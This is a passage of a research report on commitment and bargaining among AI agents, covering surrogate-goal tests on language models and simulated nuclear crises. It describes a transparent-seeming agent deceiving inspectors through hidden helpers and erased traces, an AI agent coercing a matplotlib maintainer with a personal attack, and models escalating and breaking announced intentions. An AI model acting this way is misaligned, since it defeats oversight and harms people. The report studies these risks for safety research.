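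If the players could prove whether they were stubborn, a flexible player facing a stubborn one would give in immediately. But this would make committing to stubbornness more attractive, because a committed player would get its 60 without waiting. If half of all players made this commitment, one pair in four would end in permanent conflict. Better proof can therefore replace wasteful delay with the kind of conflict that commitment races produce.

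### People facing a stubborn computer

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) tested Abreu and Gul's theory in the laboratory. Both players made an initial demand at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, each player could wait or concede, but couldn't change their demand. In some treatments, the opponent could be a person or a computer that insisted on a fixed share, and participants couldn't tell which. In a control treatment, the opponent was always a person.

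Participants made the computer's demand more often when their opponent might be a computer, so they apparently understood the benefit of being mistaken for one. Embrey and colleagues also found evidence of "complementary" players, who demanded only what a stubborn opponent's demand would leave them. But many participants still demanded an even split, and bargaining took longer than the theory predicts.

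The experiment supports the idea that people exploit doubt about who is committed. It is weaker evidence about how often they would commit themselves, because the experimenters supplied the stubborn players. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a later experiment that added outside options to a similar design. Participants imitated the computer's aggressive demands less often, but bargaining was no more efficient because they took the outside options too often.

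### Commitments that others see imperfectly

So far, each player has known what the other was demanding. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of misreading the first mover's action eliminates the advantage of moving first.

In the 60–40 game, suppose A commits to a demand and B then sees a report of it that is wrong one time in 100. If B is certain that A will demand 40, B will treat a report of 60 as a mistake and demand 60 anyway. A can then do no better than demand 40, so B's belief is correct and this outcome is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, A demands 60 and B demands 40 whatever the report. A may therefore still get 60 by committing, but moving first no longer guarantees it.

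Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. They showed that when the chance of error is small, Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the two views with the following game. Each cell shows the leader's payoff, then the follower's, in German marks.

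| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses left** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader chooses right** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the leader does better by choosing right, whatever the follower does. The follower also chooses right, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the choice, the leader should choose left, because the follower's best reply is then also left and the leader gets 4.80.

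If there is any chance of error, the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises is for both to choose right. In the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour, the leader usually chooses left, and does so 90 per cent of the time if the chance of error is 10 per cent. A signal that the leader chose right is then equally likely to be true or false, and the follower responds to it by choosing left 37.5 per cent of the time. The leader gets 4.60 on average, so it keeps most of the benefit of committing.

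The participants drew numbered chips to decide whether each follower received a true or a false signal. They met a different opponent in each round. The table shows how many leaders chose left.

| Chance of a false signal | Rounds | Leaders | Left in the first round | Left in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 5 | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 5 | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10% | 10 | 11 | 3 | 9 |

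A 10 per cent chance of error in the signal discouraged leaders at first, but most learned to commit after a few rounds because followers generally trusted the signal. In the treatments with noise, followers chose right in only 16 of the 212 cases where the signal was left. Huck and Müller suspect that leaders in the treatment without noise sometimes chose right out of boredom.

Followers may also be able to spend resources on better information. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that a contest where they can do so has an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

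These results suggest that a commitment can work without perfect proof. But Huck and Müller's participants knew how often the signals were wrong, and the errors were random. An agent that fakes a commitment can choose when to mislead the other side, and may be able to hide how often it does.

### Inspecting an AI system

Program games assume that agents can read each other's code, which may be hard with neural networks. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that systems with very different designs and training may understand each other even less well than people do, since people share an evolutionary history. The essay also suggests that later systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent, so there could be a period in which very capable systems can't yet make reliable commitments.

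An agent that has been redesigned to be transparent could still deceive others. Before the redesign, it could set up something in its environment, such as a helper that will act on its behalf, and then remove all trace of the plan from its own code. An inspector would therefore have to know the agent's history as well as its present state. Splitting an agent into small, readable modules would make inspection easier, but the agent might still use a trustworthy module for a deceptive purpose.

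Agents could instead build a much more powerful system to judge whether their commitments are sincere. According to the essay, greater intelligence probably wouldn't be enough on its own. Researchers know how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* connect, for example, but still largely can't explain how they produce its behaviour. The system would also have to keep growing along with the agents it judged, and running it might use more resources than the agreements were worth.

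An easier method would use existing trust. If A can verify B because they share many components, and B can verify C because they have a long history together, A and C can make agreements through B. But this works only if such links exist, and B could profit by lying. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues describe this danger for mediators generally in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023). Agents may not want to reveal their parameters to each other for privacy or commercial reasons, so they ask a mediator to check them. One agent can then bribe the mediator to give a false report, which no other agent can prove is false.

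Cryptography can reduce the need for a mediator. Some cryptographic methods produce a short proof that a computer ran a particular computation correctly, and can keep the details secret. An agent could use one to show that a particular model produced its decision. In 2023, according to Sun and colleagues, such methods could handle models the size of GPT-2, but made them 10 to 20 times slower. GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny compared with current leading models. Even a fast proof would show only which model made the decision, and the other side would still need to know how that model would behave in other situations.

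### Auditable delegates and attested hardware

An agent can avoid exposing all its reasoning by handing the decision to something simpler. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI system that deploys subagents bound to auditable instructions, so that the other side has to understand only the subagents. The simplest delegates are automatic devices. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions that, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union presumably built nuclear control systems that sensor readings alone could trigger.

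A flexible delegate can handle situations its designers didn't foresee better than a simple device can, but it is harder to understand and audit. If the delegate is a language model, its written instructions are only part of the evidence of how it will act, because its training also affects how it interprets them. The other side must also be sure that the principal can't replace the delegate, reverse its decisions or act without it.

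Attested hardware can help show which program a delegate is running. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement identifying the program it has loaded. B can compare this statement with a program it has already inspected, without seeing A's private data. This helps in the program games described earlier, where each side needs to know that the other has submitted the code it showed.

But B has to trust the manufacturer and believe that nobody has extracted the key. That is hard to believe if A keeps the chip in its own building, where it has time and physical access. The attestation also doesn't show that A will leave the chip switched on, or that A has no other system that could act instead. To make the commitment permanent, the chip would need exclusive control of something that matters, such as the key to an account or a machine.

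### Escrow and smart contracts

Escrow gives a third party control of money until the agents have done what they promised. B then doesn't need to understand A's reasoning, as long as A would lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain. But the size of the deposit limits what escrow can enforce. If A deposits 30, it has a reason to keep its promise when cheating would gain it 25, but not when it would gain 40. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that systems that rely on detecting and punishing violations can fail when rare opportunities are extremely profitable. They cite incidents in which people exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

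Smart contracts can hold a deposit without a conventional escrow agent, but block producers still decide which transactions a blockchain includes and in what order. They can see other users' transactions first and insert their own just before or after them. The profit from such manipulation is called maximal extractable value.

The order matters even more when agents are trying to commit first. Suppose A and B play the 60–40 game through a contract that accepts whichever demand for 60 arrives first and gives the other player 40. Being first is worth 20, so either player would pay a block producer up to 20 to put its demand ahead of the other's. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to attack the communication network to stop others' commitments from arriving.

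A further weakness is that agents can sign more than one contract. Suppose a buyer has put 100 for some parts into a smart contract, and the buyer and seller have each added a deposit of 50. The contract releases the money only if both confirm delivery, and otherwise destroys it. On its own, this gives both a reason to confirm. But after delivering the parts, the seller publishes a second contract, under which the seller forfeits 200 if it confirms before the buyer has paid an extra 40. The seller would now lose more than it gained if it confirmed without the extra payment, so the buyer pays the 40 to recover its deposit of 50. Both contracts work as written, but the seller can use them together to extort the buyer.

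Several of Sun's co-authors work for blockchain organisations, and the group is optimistic about the technology despite these weaknesses. They recommend blockchains as a place to test whether AI agents can cooperate when they could gain real money by cheating. That is a sensible use, but a contract securing a high-stakes commitment can control only what its code can reach. It can seize a deposit, but it can't stop a state from attacking or an AI system from using a weapon it controls outside the blockchain.

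### Proving what an agent would have done

All these methods work best for simple commitments, such as a payment or a fixed demand. Proof that an agent won't back down may therefore become possible before proof that an SPI hasn't made it greedier. If so, the first reliable commitment tools could make conflict more likely.

In the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, it is still an open problem how to prove what an agent would otherwise have demanded. The Center is investigating whether a surrogate goal could make such proof unnecessary. Even if it did, the other side would still need to inspect the system's goals and confirm that the developer had really handed over control of the bargaining. The Center says that if proof became unnecessary, getting the timing of surrogate goals right would become a priority, because they may work only if developers add them before settling any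 demands.

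## Tests with language-model agents

A surrogate goal works only if an agent responds to a surrogate threat as it would have responded to the original one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether developers can get language models to respond this way. As far as they knew, these were the first experiments on surrogate goals.

### One hundred and one threats

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then reviewed them all and corrected most by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to pay for a listing in its online directory. The text gives the price of the listing and the cost to ScamCo of spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. ScamCo then makes one of three threats.

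- Default threat: it will spread the rumours.
- Surrogate threat: it will burn the same amount of its own money.
- Pointless threat: it will spend the money on something neither side cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas and throwing them away.

The model's task is to judge whether David should give in. With the surrogate goal, it should respond to the threat to burn money as it would to the threat to spread rumours, but still ignore the pointless threat involving pizzas. Threats like this are included to identify models that give in without considering what the threatener would do.

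In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial because such models already treat default and surrogate threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to default ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from their training text, where someone who threatens to bake very salty bread probably has reason to think the other person would mind. They therefore told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones, with examples of each.

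### Measuring whether the responses match

The researchers asked each model about each threat 20 times and counted how often it gave in. Let p be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the default threat, and q the probability that the model with the surrogate goal gives in to the surrogate threat. Their main measure is the average of (q − p)² over all scenarios, which is 0 if p and q are always equal. It would be 0.001 if p and q differed by about 3 percentage points in every scenario.

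Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. If a model gives in to both threats exactly half the time, the observed frequencies will still differ by chance. Their squared difference will average 0.025, as though the probabilities were 16 points apart. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the part they expect from chance. With p̂ and q̂ as the observed frequencies, the estimate for one scenario is

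(q̂ − p̂)² − q̂(1 − q̂)/19 − p̂(1 − p̂)/19.

If the model gives in to each threat 10 times out of 20, the estimate is about −0.026. A true squared difference can't be negative, but the estimate is correct on average, and its errors tend to cancel out over many scenarios.

### Prompting, training and translating

The simplest method is to give the model written instructions, called a prompt, along with the scenario. The prompt explains surrogate goals and instructs the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 exactly like a threatener spending $1,000 to harm the user, and to disregard the surrogate goal in every other situation. It also lists examples of what does and doesn't count as a surrogate threat.

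Another method is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. The researchers trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to answer each surrogate threat with the response a model had given to the matching default threat. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. In two of the three main versions, the training answers contained reasoning about the default threat and never mentioned surrogate goals. This worked surprisingly well, though the researchers had thought it might confuse the model. GPT-3.5 did better when trained on its own answers than on those of the more powerful GPT-4. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on default and pointless threats to keep the rest of its behaviour stable.

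The last method divides the task into three steps, each a separate request to a model.

1. Detect: does the text contain a threat by somebody to burn their own money?
2. Translate: if so, rewrite the text so that the threatener makes a more usual threat at the same cost.
3. Respond: decide what to do about the rewritten text, or about the original text if there was no such threat.

The model that responds receives only a threat to spread rumours. It isn't told that ScamCo really threatened to burn money, so it can't reason that refusing would do David no harm. In the advertising dispute, that reasoning tempted Bob to refuse every surrogate threat. If the detection and translation steps worked perfectly, the responses would match by design. They would no longer be guaranteed to match if the model did all three steps in one conversation, because the original threat and the explanation of surrogate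 goals could still influence its decision. The researchers also tried a version with a translator that they had fine-tuned on 71 of the scenarios.

### How well each method worked

| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | More than 10 points |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5 points |
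| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The prompt also changed how models responded to default threats, while fine-tuning and the three steps left those responses almost unchanged. With only a prompt, Bob may therefore be worse off if Alice ignores the surrogate goal, even though Baumann expected a surrogate goal to do no harm in that case. The three steps didn't make models give in to pointless threats more often, and fine-tuning generally didn't either. The prompt's effect on responses to pointless threats varied by model.

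The last column of the table comes from 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat. In 266 of them, someone plans to burn it, often as performance art, and in the other 950 the fire would be accidental. Preventing the fire can be sensible for other reasons, so the researchers measured only how much each method changed the model's usual behavior. The three steps do well on this measure because a model that detects no surrogate threat receives the original text.

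Fine-tuning and the three steps had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The prompt made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of them, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. GPT-4, which was about as capable, was unaffected. On a test of truthfulness, only the prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with statements about goals and personality. The three steps left the answers to 197 such statements unchanged, while the prompt changed a few and made GPT-4 refuse far more often.

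GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation step, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Translation requires a model to write out a realistic threat, so its safety training may have caused the refusals. The refusals also weaken the comparison between the two best methods, because GPT-3.5 was the only model the researchers fine-tuned to respond to threats, and the three steps worked least reliably on it.

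### How close a match has to be

Even a small mismatch can matter to a threatener. In the advertising dispute, threatening to advertise was worth $80 to Alice when the agent gave in with probability 0.6. If the agent gave in to surrogate threats with probability 0.57, a surrogate threat would be worth as much to her only if she risked $79 instead of $100. At a probability of 0.5, she could risk only $40. The squared difference doesn't show whether a model gives in too often or too rarely. Errors in both directions might partly cancel out for a threatener who can't predict them, but a consistent bias towards refusing surrogate threats would lead her to make the original threat instead.

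The scenarios in the experiments fixed the threat in advance, so they can't show whether Alice would switch to threatening to burn money or believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

The researchers also limited the models' responses to giving in or refusing. A real restaurant owner could answer rumours with an advertising campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. Because the researchers wrote instructions to make the models' decisions vary, the results are weak evidence of how often such agents would give in without those instructions.

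Another weakness of the translation step is that the translator isn't instructed to check whether the threatener could have carried out the threat it substitutes. Its instructions are to replace burning money with a more intuitive threat at the same cost. The scenarios usually mention a harmful action the threatener could have taken and its cost, which the translator can use. But without a check, the agent might give in to someone like Dan, who couldn't have run any advertisements.

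The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow a prompt more precisely. But the contrast between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 suggests that greater capability alone doesn't prevent side effects. The three steps may be easier for an outsider to check than a fine-tuned model, because the instructions and connecting code are short and readable. The outsider would still have to trust the underlying model and make sure Bob doesn't remove the translation step.

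### Simulated nuclear crises

There is more evidence about how newer models make threats than about how they respond to surrogate threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

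No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The most accommodating choice the models made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all choices. Payne also examined 268 nuclear-level actions, which include alerts and threats as well as attacks. The opponent became less aggressive in the next turn after only 25 per cent of these actions, and after only 18 per cent of the uses of tactical nuclear weapons.

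If agents behaved this way in real disputes, most of the damage would come from threats they carried out, which is the harm surrogate goals are meant to prevent. But many of the attacks were also a way to win territory, so surrogate threats couldn't have replaced them.

The design of the games may also explain part of this behaviour. Every game produced a winner, and in some scenarios leaders were warned that they would lose allies if they backed down. Leaders could make announcements, but they could not bind themselves, sign an enforceable agreement or agree on a less destructive fallback. The games therefore did not test whether models would use the tools this report describes. Payne suggests that the models' training may make them unwilling to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

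### What the announcements were worth

When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. It went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases at the middle levels of escalation and in 60 per cent at the highest levels. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adapt to it. Gemini did what it had announced about half the time overall.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed even more with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Opponents that had come to predict restraint failed to predict the escalation. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Renegotiation programs need proof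 of what an agent would do in other circumstances, and the change still illustrates why watching the agent is a poor substitute.

Payne also concludes that credibility on both sides sped up escalation instead of deterring it. His evidence comes from the games in which each model played against itself.

| Game | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear use | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
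| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

This only weakly supports the conclusion. There is only one game per model, and the pair with the least credibility was the first to use nuclear weapons. The two highly credible pairs' games also went very differently, so the models' other tendencies probably mattered more.

Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. They caused both of the all-out nuclear wars that GPT-5.2 started, while Gemini once chose such a war deliberately. An agent committed to punishing every attack would punish accidental ones too, unless the other side could prove that it hadn't intended them.

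### Coercion and trade outside the war room

An AI agent has already tried to coerce somebody outside a simulation. According to Anthropic (2026), a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a change that an autonomous agent submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A surrogate goal would not have helped if the agent attacked him without first making a threat that he could redirect.

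Most bargaining between AI agents will probably be about ordinary trades. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared how language-model agents, Bayesian agents and 216 people traded coloured chips. Each player knew what the chips were worth to itself but not to the others. The Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, earned the most by proposing aggressive trades. This suggests that developers who want profitable negotiators may have a reason to make them demanding.

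*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) introduces a wider set of market tests, including ones with monopoly sellers and instalment purchases. These tests can show how well agents bargain over price, but they are less useful for studying surrogate goals because the buyer and seller normally keep what they had when a sale falls through.

### Whether models can reason about SPIs

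An agent that chooses its own commitments has to recognise when an SPI would help. The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing tests of whether language models can do this. Some of the tests check whether a model recommends commitments that could rule out an SPI. For example, a model might help a user commit irrevocably to demanding 60 per cent of a resource without mentioning that the user could first look for a less harmful fallback.

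Other tests check whether a model can tell if a particular arrangement meets a given definition of an SPI, or whether it treats disputed questions about SPIs as settled. The Center plans to start with conversations, move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents, and eventually use simulations such as Payne's.

Refusing an SPI is sometimes reasonable, so the Center wants to find refusals that rest on clear mistakes, such as confused reasoning about the other side's incentives, rather than simply count how often a model refuses. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for such tests and a rough account of which failures are unambiguously bad.

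The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on its initial tests of commitments and a benchmark of reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that was still under construction. The benchmark's planned tasks include finding errors in theoretical claims and noticing when a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". The Center's anecdotal impression is that current models are "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs", even when it gives them a lot of background, though they do help with some tasks.

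The Center expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it isn't sure how much it can learn about future models from current ones. Poor reasoning about SPIs is a bigger obstacle for some proposals than for others. In Oesterheld and colleagues' three-step method, the model that decides whether to give in doesn't need any concept of a surrogate goal, because the developers built the idea into the other steps. But an agent that has to negotiate a new SPI with a stranger can't rely on developers having done this in advance.
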